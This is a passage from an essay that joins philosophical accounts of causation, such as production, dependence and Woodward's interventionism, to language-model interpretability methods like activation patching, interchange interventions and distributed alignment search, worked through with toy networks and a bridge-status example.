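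Wesley Salmon proposed that a real causal process can transmit a mark. If we put a red filter in the beam just before it reaches one point on the wall, the spot turns red at that point but doesn't stay red as it moves on. If Suzy scratches her rock before throwing it, the scratch travels with it. But some things that aren't causal processes pass this test. In Philip Kitcher's example, a car's shadow moves along a wall. If a passenger holds a flag out of the window, the shadow carries the flag's shape from then on, even though one position of the shadow doesn't cause the next. The definition also seems circular, because a mark is a change that a causal interaction makes, and an interaction counts as causal if it leaves a mark.

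Later versions replace the mark with a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, whose total stays the same when objects interact. Suzy's rock gives the bottle momentum, and Billy's doesn't. Phil Dowe's version doesn't require anything to pass between objects. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, recount his example of a spaceship drifting through empty space. Dowe thought its earlier states cause its later ones, although it exchanges no energy with anything.

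Process theories give the same verdicts as Hall on the two stories, and they also deny that omissions are causes. But Kistler reports the objection that physical transmission is nearly everywhere. For example, Billy's rock reflects light onto the bottle, so it transmits some energy to it. Kistler replies that the effect we want to explain determines which process matters. The relevant process is harder to identify when meaning is involved. If Mary asks Peter to stand up and he does, the energy in the sound of her voice seems irrelevant, since he stood up because of what she asked.

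The bridge report raises the same difficulty. The words "open" and "closed" reach a language model through the same kind of electrical signal. By following the signal, we could show that a physical process links the operator's keyboard to the model, but not that it mattered which word the operator typed. In Kistler's own view, two things make an ordinary causal claim true: a physical process links the two events, and the relevant feature of the cause makes a difference to the relevant feature of the effect. For a belief about the bridge, the relevant feature of the cause would be what the status line reports, not just that a line arrived.

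### Woodward's rule

De Grefte and Gebharter apply James Woodward's interventionist account to Goldman's theory. Woodward's basic rule for actual causes is about variables, which can take different values, such as whether Suzy throws. X's having the value x is an actual cause of Y's having the value y if these are the actual values and, for at least one route from X to Y, an intervention on X changes Y while Y's direct causes that are not on that route stay fixed at their actual values.

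To apply the rule to the bottle, we need a model of how the variables affect one another. A common one, from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, works like this:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit

The bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

In the actual story, Suzy and Billy both throw, only Suzy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters. If we change only Suzy's throw, her rock doesn't hit, Billy's does, and the bottle still shatters. Whether Billy's rock hits is a direct cause of whether the bottle shatters, and it is not on the path that runs from Suzy's throw through her own rock. If we hold it at its actual value, "does not hit", and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because if we hold Suzy's rock at "hits", the bottle shatters whether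 or not he throws.

The result depends on which variables the model includes. If it contains only the two throws and the bottle, Billy's throw is a direct cause that we have to hold at "throws". Removing Suzy's throw then changes nothing, so the rule no longer counts her throw as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, also object to the way the fuller model gets the right answer. When we hold Billy's rock at "does not hit" and remove Suzy's throw, we imagine Billy throwing and missing, although we know his throw was accurate. His rock failed to hit only because it arrived too late, and they think a definition should use that fact directly.

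The rule fails if both rocks hit at the same instant, which is a case of overdetermination: two causes are active and each is enough for the effect. If we hold Billy's rock at "hits", the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws, and if we hold Suzy's at "hits", it shatters whether or not Billy throws. The rule therefore counts neither throw as a cause, though most people think both are. De Grefte and Gebharter acknowledge in a footnote that this basic version has problems with preemption and overdetermination, and they point to Halpern and Pearl for a more sophisticated one.

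Woodward's rule counts Billy's shot in the escort story as a cause, since the bombing wouldn't have happened without it. It also counts Suzy's throw as a cause, so it doesn't distinguish her throw, which was linked to its effect by a chain of events, from Billy's shot, which wasn't. A rule of this kind can identify some cases of production by holding the backup fixed, but an event can satisfy the rule without producing the effect.

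### One notion or two?

Some philosophers think only production is causation. The dissertation *Production, not Dependence* argues that to cause something is to make it happen, and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. On this view, we call omissions causes because we confuse causing with explaining. This view would also explain why the law usually holds people liable for failing to act only if they already had a duty to act.

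Hall partly agrees. People call Suzy's throw a cause without hesitation but waver over Billy's shot, so production seems to be the more central notion. He still counts dependence as causal, because we rely on it when we explain events and decide what to do. Excluding dependence also has counterintuitive results. Dowe calls causing by omission or prevention "quasi-causation", so on his account holding someone's head under water only quasi-causes her to drown, since it works by preventing her from getting oxygen. De Vreese and Weber complain that Dowe relies on our intuitions when he criticizes rival theories but overrules those intuitions when they count against his own. This is a fair criticism of how he argues, but he may still be right about omissions.

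Woodward rejects the distinction from the other side. He thinks that Billy's firing is "straightforwardly a cause of the bombing" and that we don't need a separate concept for it. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes certain enzymes only when lactose is present. Normally a protein blocks the genes for those enzymes. A substance formed from lactose disables the protein, and the genes become active. This is double prevention, as in the escort case, but biologists readily call the substance a cause.

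De Vreese and Weber answer that biologists do make a distinction, since they call this negative control and contrast it with positive control, in which a substance acts directly on the genes. I think this shows less than they need.

 Having two names for two mechanisms doesn't show that "cause" has two senses, any more than flying and driving give "travel" two senses.

A different objection is that Hall's conclusion doesn't follow from the conflict. He needs all five claims to be true, and we could reject some of them instead. According to Kistler, Jonathan Schaffer accepts omissions as causes and concludes that causes needn't be local, intrinsic or transitive. De Vreese and Weber think that an opponent of Hall who wants a single concept of causation has to find something that production and dependence share and that non-causes lack. They consider this difficult but not impossible.

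Hall's two notions also don't seem to fit some cases. Francis Longworth describes a man driving steadily down an empty highway when a drunk driver runs a red light and hits his car. The man's driving helped to produce the accident, and the accident depended on it, but we wouldn't normally call his driving a cause. Hall can reply that it is a cause in his generous sense, just as oxygen is a cause of a fire.

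Hall raises a harder case. Suppose a second escort would have shot Enemy down if Billy hadn't. Billy's shot neither produced the bombing nor made a difference to whether it happened, yet we are inclined to give him some credit. If Suzy's plane is protected by an impenetrable shield instead of a second escort, that inclination mostly disappears. Hall suggests that in the first version we hold fixed the fact that the second escort didn't fire, much as we would hold backups fixed under Woodward's rule. He isn't sure this works, and he leaves the problem open.

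### A definition that combines them

Beckers and Vennekens define C as an actual cause of E if C produces E and C's absence would not have produced E. They prove that E depends on C exactly when C produces E and C's absence would have produced the absence of E, which is a stronger condition. Every case of dependence is therefore a case of causation on their definition, and every case of causation involves production, but neither holds in reverse.

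Suzy's throw passes. It produced the shattering, and although Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown, her not throwing would have played no part in that. Billy's throw fails because his rock arrived after the bottle had broken and so produced nothing. When both rocks hit at once, both throws pass, which agrees with most people's view that both are causes.

The other half of the definition deals with cases like a railway switch. An engineer flips the switch, sending a train down the left-hand track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Flipping the switch helped produce the train's arrival, but not flipping it would have done the same by the other track. Beckers and Vennekens conclude that the flip did not cause the arrival. They require a cause to play a role that its absence would not have played, a principle that Carolina Sartorio also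 defends. Woodward's rule gives the opposite answer if the model has a variable for each track. With the right-hand track held empty, not flipping the switch leaves both tracks empty, and the train never arrives.

The definition has an awkward consequence for preemption. Suppose again that Billy would throw only if Suzy didn't, and that he can't miss. Her not throwing would have produced the shattering through Billy, so her actual throw isn't a cause. Beckers and Vennekens accept this because they think the case has the same structure as the railway switch. They explain our intuition that Suzy broke the bottle by saying that a real Billy might miss. Once the model allows for that, her throw counts as a cause. But it is odd that whether Suzy broke the bottle should depend on the accuracy of a throw Billy never made. Hall's analysis avoids this problem because it matches her throw to one made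 without Billy there.

The definition also achieves its unity by changing what production means. Beckers and Vennekens allow absences as links in a productive chain, which Hall does not, so they can say that Billy's shot produces the bombing by way of Enemy's not attacking. They illustrate the advantage of this change with an example of Hall's. Suppose that E happens only if both C and D happen. In more detail, C triggers E but also triggers a blocker that would stop E, and D disables the blocker. D seems to help produce E in the simpler description, but in the detailed one it only prevents something that would have prevented E. Hall concludes that whether D is a producer depends on the level of description, while Beckers and Vennekens get the same answer at both levels.

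According to Beckers and Vennekens, Hall later abandoned the view that there are two concepts of causation. Even if we use one word for both, the two stories still differ, because a chain of events links Suzy's throw to the bottle and none links Billy's shot to the bombing.

### What each notion is good for

Hall supports the distinction by looking at what philosophers use causation to explain, such as how a thing persists over time. For an electron now to be the same one as a moment ago, its earlier state must be a cause of its later state. If the earlier state had merely prevented something that would have prevented the later one, they wouldn't be states of the same electron. If the earlier state produced the later one, it wouldn't matter that a backup process would have put an electron in the same place anyway. Persistence therefore seems to need production.

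To make a decision, you need to know how the result depends on your choice. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench but probably lose if you play. You should stay on the bench, even though you could help to produce a win only by playing. Production matters to a decision only if you care about it for its own sake, for example because you want to be one of the people who brought about the win.

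Explanations can use either notion. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips, and her rock breaks the window. Suzy's throw explains what led up to the breaking, while Billy's trip explains why the window broke even though he was on his way to stop her.

Hall also lists knowledge, perception and mental content among the things philosophers have tried to explain causally. He doesn't discuss any of the three, so he never considers whether a causal account of knowledge like Goldman's needs production or dependence.

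## How patching and interchange tests work

We can take away Suzy's throw only in imagination, but patching lets a researcher actually make such a change inside a language model.

### A single patch

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which activations carry the information about the landmark, a researcher would:

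1. Choose a second text that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre text and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum text, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.
4. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run on the Colosseum text.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the model used it. She then patches other places, and might start with the whole running sum at each layer and position before moving on to smaller parts, down to a single neuron, which is one number in a layer. She can also restrict the effect of a patch to one route through the model.

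The difference between the two texts determines what a patch can reveal. If the second text were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would find where the model represents the language of the text. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would find the part of the model that determines which fact about the Colosseum it recalls. None of these comparisons would find activations that are the same for both texts, even if the model couldn't answer without them.

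### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is whether the answer changes. But many parts of a model may each contribute a little, and this measure would make only the one that happened to change the answer seem to matter. Probabilities are also misleading, because the same change in a score can affect them very differently. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to an answer's score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

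They prefer the gap between the scores of two answers, which researchers call the logit difference. For the bridge,

LD = score of "open" − score of "closed".

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a part of the model that favors words about bridges, doesn't change the gap between them. But if the gap strongly favors the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model can push the gap toward zero, which looks like progress toward the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual scores as well.

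Let x be the text that the model is reading, x′ the other text, and h the activation that we replace. The indirect effect is

IE = LD(x, with h set to its value on x′) − LD(x).

The effect is called indirect because it is the part of the text's influence that passes through h. In an invented example, the gap is 4 when the report has "Status: open" and −3 when it has "Status: closed". We run the model on the first report, replace the state h with the corresponding state from the second, and the gap falls to −1. The indirect effect is −1 − 4 = −5, and the model now answers "closed". Changing the status line itself changes the gap by −7, so the patch produces five sevenths of the full change.

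Gaps vary in size between texts, so researchers often normalize them before comparing results. *For What Reason?* (2026), which tests how models distinguish causes from contrasts, normalizes the gap between "able" and "unable".

### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Researchers usually call the text that leads to the answer under study the clean text, and the altered version the corrupted text. Noising patches a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the model needs the original state to keep its answer. Denoising patches a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether that state is enough to bring the answer back.

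In the bridge example, noising moved the gap from 4 to −1, so the model needed the state to keep answering "open". Now suppose we run the model on the "closed" report with the state from the "open" report inserted, and the gap rises only from −3 to −1. The model still answers "closed", so the state is not enough to restore the answer "open".

The two directions can disagree because the rest of the model is doing different things. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that for a single part of a model

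effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction,

where both effects count as positive if the clean value favors the clean answer. The interaction measures how much the part's effect depends on what the rest of the model is carrying. In the bridge example, it is 5 − 2 = 3.

They also ranked attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier positions, by the size of each effect. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) on a task where the clean and corrupted texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on a task about names where the texts differed more. A list of a model's most important parts can therefore depend heavily on which way researchers patched.

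Heimersheim and Nanda give two simple cases. Suppose that a part C is active only if both A and B are. Noising either A or B turns C off, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising either one turns C on, but noising either one does nothing, because the other is enough. The second case shows that a patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched part carries the relevant information, because another part may carry it too. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, therefore goes too far in telling readers that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere.

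Successful denoising is also easy to misread. A model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one neuron that responds to the two words together. If we corrupt the whole text and restore only that neuron's output, the model gives the right answer again. This doesn't mean the model can do without the earlier activations for "Nobel" and "Peace", because the neuron's restored value was computed from them in the clean run.

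Noising is the more common default, but researchers use both directions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' responses, noises by default and offers denoising as an option. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) uses denoising, measuring how far a clean value restores the answer in a corrupted run. Both directions show only that a state was needed or enough for the texts tested, not in general.

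### Replacing a state with zero, an average or noise

A researcher who has no suitable second text can instead replace a state with a fixed value. The crudest choice is zero, but zero usually has no special meaning inside a network, so setting a state to zero doesn't simply switch it off. It may also remove much more than the researcher wants to test. The state that carries "open" might also carry the information that the text is in English and is about a bridge, and losing any of these could change the answer. Mueller (2024) says in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally don't regard zero as a principled choice except for units that are normally at zero.

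Another option is to replace the state with its average over many texts. The average is at least a typical size, and it removes what is particular to the current text while keeping what most texts share. But the state may never take that value. If a state is near 1 for open bridges and near −1 for closed ones, its average is near 0, which represents neither.

Researchers can also corrupt the text by adding random noise to the lists of numbers that represent its words at the start of the run. This makes the model lose its answer, and the researchers then restore one clean activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to study how a model recalls facts. It needs no second text, but it is sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng's team used, the model could recover the right answer on its own.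 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports evidence that a model works differently internally in a corrupted run than in a clean one.

Taking the replacement value from a real second text avoids some of these problems, because the model itself produces that value when run on that text. This is one reason *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses such replacements in all its evaluations.

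### Testing a hypothesis about the algorithm

The patches described so far show that a state matters and roughly which difference between the texts it responds to. An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, that a state plays a particular role in a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into three stages: writing down an algorithm that might explain what the network does, proposing which part of the network corresponds to each of the algorithm's intermediate results, and intervening on both the algorithm and the network to see whether their outputs agree.

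Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it works as follows:

S = x + y

output = S + z

In the second stage, we propose that a place in the network, L, holds S. In the third, we use two inputs, a base that the network is working on and a source that supplies the replacement.

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 6 for the base. In the source run, S is 4 + 5 = 9, so if we set S to 9 in the algorithm and keep the base's z at 3, the output is 12. To make the corresponding change in the network, we store the activation at L while it processes (4, 5, 6), substitute that activation at L while it processes (1, 2, 3), and read the output.

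If the output is 12, it matches the prediction. If it is still 6, replacing the activation at L made no difference. An output of 15 would suggest that L holds the sum of all three numbers, since 4 + 5 + 6 = 15.

One match is weak evidence, and this one fits two other hypotheses as well as the hypothesis that L holds x + y. If the network adds y and z first and L holds their sum, the source supplies 5 + 6 = 11, the base supplies x = 1, and the output is again 12. If L holds x + z, the output is 4 + 6 + 2, which is also 12. The three hypotheses agree because each number in the source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base. With (2, 4, 9) as the source, the predicted output is 9 if L holds x + y, 14 if it holds y + z, and 13 if it holds x + z, so this source can be used to distinguish them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares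 rival hypotheses of this kind about how GPT-2 small adds three numbers.

To establish that the network implements the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues require a match for every base and source, and a similar result for the place that holds z. With numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs. For most tasks researchers can't check every pair, and trained networks rarely match perfectly anyway, so they report a score instead:

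interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which the network's output equals the algorithm's prediction ÷ all pairs tested.

Suppose we test 200 pairs and the outputs match on 170, for a score of 85%. In 20 of the pairs, though, x + y is the same for the base and the source, as with (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8). The predicted output for these pairs is the ordinary answer, so a network that adds correctly could produce it without using L. If all 20 matched, the score on the other 180 is 150 ÷ 180, or about 83%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out the extreme case, in which the base and the source are always the same input and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

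A network can give the right answer every time and still fail some of these tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that correctly handles all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. But it scores only 81.25% against a hypothesized algorithm with two intermediate variables, because its output differs from the algorithm's in 6 of the 32 interventions.

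The same method works on language models. The MIB benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. If the model also answers 32 when we make the same swap in its internals, that supports the hypothesis about where it stores the carry.

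### When a variable is spread over many neurons

The addition example assumes that we can point to a place that holds S and nothing else. In real networks, one neuron may help to represent several things, and one thing may be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. True is 1 and false is 0. The network has two neurons,

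h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p. We take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If we replace p in the algorithm with its source value, both inputs are true, so the predicted output is "true". In the network, we replace h₁ with its source value, 0.60, and leave h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

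The network does hold p, but across both neurons. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ is always equal to p, apart from rounding. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction. If we write v for the list of weights (0.94, 0.34), the amount of a state h along this direction is v·h, the sum of each neuron's value times its weight. To replace only this amount, we compute

new state = base state + (v·source state − v·base state) × v.

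The amount along v is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, so the new state is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true", as predicted. Here we could work out the direction from the formulas for the neurons, but in a language model the state may have thousands of numbers and nobody knows the weights in advance.

Geiger and colleagues find these directions with distributed alignment search. It starts with a random direction and makes the replacement on many pairs of base and source inputs. Each time, it compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the direction slightly to bring the two closer together, keeping the network's weights fixed. The final score should come from pairs that the search hasn't used.

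They tried the search on a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first checks each pair separately. Directions found by the search scored 100%, while the best result from a search through groups of whole neurons was 60%. They computed these scores on the training pairs, so the scores show how well a direction can fit but not how well it carries over to new pairs.

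A variable may need several directions, and the researcher must choose how many. Too few can leave out part of the variable, and too many can bring in other information from the source. A later version called Boundless DAS learns the number during the search, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes it as an alternative to searching by hand. Researchers still have to find the right layer and position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which tests variables with only two values, trains a single direction separately at each candidate layer and position.

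Distributed alignment search did best among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared for locating variables, but its scores varied greatly by task. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, the best layer scored 99% for the answer to easy science questions. For the carry in addition, the best layer scored only 65%, even though the model gets 96% of the addition questions right. The model may not add by carrying, or it may store the carry in a form that the method can't find. The second explanation is plausible because Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report substantial gains from a team whose methods could find more complicated patterns than directions.

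Researchers have to supply the hypothesis before the search begins. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the original method and three of its successors all take their training target from an algorithm that somebody has already written down. A flexible search can also find directions that pass the test for the wrong reasons, partly because the new state mixes two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such mixtures often fall outside the range of states that the network normally produces, even when each half came from an ordinary run.

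### Testing the bridge model

For the bridge report, the algorithm reads the status line, stores the status, and answers with it. The rival hypothesis is that the model stores the day of the week and answers "open" on weekdays and "closed" on Sundays. We can write four reports, one for each combination of Tuesday or Sunday with "Status: open" or "Status: closed". We then choose a state after the status line where the model may store the status.

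Four reports give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, counting those in which both are the same report. The status hypothesis predicts that the patched model will answer with the source's status. If the model answers all four reports correctly but doesn't use the state we chose, its answer will always match the base's status. The base and source have the same status in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the model will score 50%. A score of 50% is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis, and the informative pairs are the 8 in which the status differs.

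Suppose the model goes by the weekday, and the state carries the weekday. The model will be wrong about two of the reports, Tuesday with "closed" and Sunday with "open". Researchers often drop texts that the model gets wrong, as Mueller and colleagues do in this part of their benchmark, and that would leave only Tuesday with "open" and Sunday with "closed". In those two reports the weekday and the status agree, so replacing the weekday would change the answer exactly as the status hypothesis predicts, and the model would score 100%. We can avoid mistaking the weekday for the status by keeping all four reports, or by noticing that the filter removed half of them.

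The state might also carry the answer instead of the status. If we patch late enough in the model, we may be copying the word it is about to produce. To distinguish these cases, we can ask opposite yes-or-no questions about the two reports. The base report has "Status: open" and the question "Is the bridge closed?", so the answer is "no". The source report has "Status: closed" and the question "Is the bridge open?", so the answer is also "no". If the state carries only the status, the patched model should answer the base's question as if the bridge were closed and say "yes". If the state carries the answer, the model should still say "no".

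## What a passed test shows about dependence

Suppose the bridge model passes, so that it answers with the source's status on all 8 informative pairs, and the opposite questions confirm that the state isn't just carrying the answer. This shows that, for the four reports we wrote, the answer depends on the value at one internal place when we replace that value with one from another of the four.

The model may also hold the status in other places. If a different operator wrote "bridge passable", the model might handle that through a state we never touched. The state we tested may also carry something that only accompanies the status in our four reports, such as which word appears after the colon. In the line "Status: not closed", the word is "closed" but the bridge is open. If a state from a report with that line makes the model answer "closed", the state probably carries the word.

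### One answer on one occasion

An interchange score describes what a model tends to do, but whether the model knows a particular fact depends on how one particular belief came about. De Grefte and Gebharter point out that Woodward's theory is mainly about general claims, such as that smoking is relevant to whether people get lung cancer, rather than claims about particular cases, such as that Pete's smoking 20 cigarettes a day from 1990 to 2000 caused his cancer in 2002. A score of 85% supports a general claim, so a model with that score may still have relied on the weekday when it answered this morning.

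With a language model, we can test directly whether a particular answer depended on a particular state. A model that runs twice on the same text computes the same activations, so a researcher can repeat this morning's run and patch it. If replacing a state with one from a "closed" report changes the answer to "closed", then this morning's answer depended on the replaced state. The pairs that have this morning's report as the base therefore matter most for whether the model knew this morning. The other pairs help to show whether it could easily have gone wrong. If the patch changes nothing, the state may still have been a cause, because a backup could have supplied the same answer.

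A passed test also covers only the last part of the route from the report to the answer. Even if the state depends on the status line and the answer depends on the state, the answer may not depend on the status line, because dependence doesn't always carry over along a chain. In the alarm clock story, the enemy pilot would have overslept without the alarm, and Suzy would have bombed her target anyway. Mueller expects such failures to be normal in neural networks, because influence can usually get around any one neuron or attention head. To find out whether the answer depends on the status line, we also have to change the line itself and leave the inside of the model alone.

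### Is a patch a proper intervention?

In Woodward's theory, any effect that an intervention on X has on Y must go through X. Whether a patch meets this condition depends on what X is.

If X is a list of numbers at one layer and position, a patch easily meets the condition, since it overwrites those numbers and any other changes result from that. But we want to know about the status, and the same numbers may also carry the weekday. If the source report contains "Sunday" and "closed", the patch changes the stored weekday along with the stored status, and the weekday might affect the answer separately. In that case, the patch is a proper intervention on the numbers but not on the status.

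One remedy is to choose a source that differs from the base only in the status, though this isn't always easy. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) looked at test pairs meant to show how a model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. Some pairs replace "senators" with "minister", which changes the noun as well as the number. The extra change didn't matter here, because changing only the noun had no effect on the output on average.

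The other remedy is to replace only the part of the state that carries the status, such as a direction found by distributed alignment search. This can avoid transferring the weekday as well, but it creates a problem that replacing the whole state does not.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes a number x and computes

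h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃,

so the output is always x. Nothing reads h₁, and they call it disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because changing it would change the output but it is 0 for every input. All the work goes through h₃.

Now let the base be 1, with the state (1, 0, 1), and the source 5, with the state (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The state's component along this direction is 1/√2 in the base and 5/√2 in the source, so the patch adds 4/√2 × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

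This is what we would expect if the direction carried x. But h₃, the copy of x that the network uses, is still 1. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which the network ignores, and used it to switch on h₂, which is never active in an ordinary run. The patch fails Woodward's condition for an intervention on h₃, because its effect on the output doesn't pass through h₃.

Makelov and his co-authors report the same thing in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about which name came first, but had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Makelov's group still used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP,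 and for another in the running sum after layer 8. In the table, a reduction of more than 100% means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name.

| State replaced | Reduction in the gap between the two names' scores | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
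| Whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one learned direction within it removed almost half of the gap. The MLP state has 3,072 numbers, but the MLP passes on only 768, so at least three quarters of the state's dimensions can't affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. They therefore trust the direction in the running sum, which they also checked in other ways, but not the one in the MLP.

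### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, say that the supposed illusion is only a fact about how the network's states are arranged. They also argue that removing the unread part is a bad check, because it would reject even h₃. The output does not depend on part of the h₃ direction, since raising h₃ by 0.8 and lowering h₂ by 0.4 leaves 2h₂ + h₃ unchanged. By their calculation, if we remove that part and patch from 5 into 1 along what remains, the output is only 1.8.

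This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code scales it back to length 1, and claim that scaling would make the problem worse. With scaling, the output is 5, so the check passes h₃. It also passes the misleading direction, because the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output turns both candidates into that direction. So in the toy network the check can't tell the good direction from the bad one, though not for the reason they give.

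Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the labels in the toy network are artificial. If we describe its three numbers in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction becomes the working one. They think real models are different, because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the running sum.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about the 4.2%. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they regard a direction that changes so few answers as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the gap between scores. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the gap has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer the gap because three parts of a model that each removed half of it would together reverse the answer. That is a good reason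 to use it when looking for the parts of a mechanism. But to tell whether a particular answer depended on a particular state, we need to know whether the answer changed, and in more than 95% of these runs it didn't.

Requiring the answer to change doesn't rule out every misleading patch, since the one in the toy network changes the output completely. Both sides accept that forcing the state to the new value would change the output, but they disagree about whether this tells us how the network works. Philosophers who follow David Lewis test for dependence by imagining the world changed just enough to remove the cause, and a similar restriction helps here. When we ask whether the model would still have said "open" if its state had been different, we mean the state it would have had if the report had said "closed", not a value that no report could produce.

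### States the network never produces

Patching can put a network into a state outside its normal range, and dormant pathways are a special case of this problem. Grant and colleagues show how easily it happens. Suppose each state of a network is a pair of numbers, and the states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a state outside almost any shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and each produced states that differed from the natural ones.

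A state outside the normal range can be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, a patch can set it to 3 instead of its usual value near 1 without changing anything. An abnormal state is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, because the test then confirms a hypothesis about a mechanism that played no part. It can also change behavior that the test doesn't check, such as the model's answer to an unrelated question. Whether the state is harmful depends on the claim, since a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model ordinarily gets its answer through the hypothesized mechanism, but not the claim that the patch changes the answer.

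Grant and colleagues added a penalty during the search to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty reduced the divergence and left accuracy the same. If accuracy had collapsed, we would have reason to think the earlier success relied on unnatural states. The researchers present the penalty as only a step toward a solution.

### When a part does more than the whole

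For comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose copying the whole state from the source run at the same place and measuring how far the answer moves. This involves no search, so it can't be fitted to the desired result. In one example, a small model reads a movie review and has to continue it with a word like "great" or "terrible". Tanyel and Ayvaz measured each patch against the effect of swapping the entire review for one with the opposite sentiment. Copying the whole state at the review's verb, partway through the model, moved the answer by 9% of that effect. Copying a single learned direction from the same state moved it by 86%.

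Patching part of a state can change the answer more than patching the whole state, if the rest of the state would have pushed the answer back. In the small network above, patching the misleading direction raises h₂ to 2, but copying the whole state from the source leaves h₂ at 0 because the rest of the state cancels the change.

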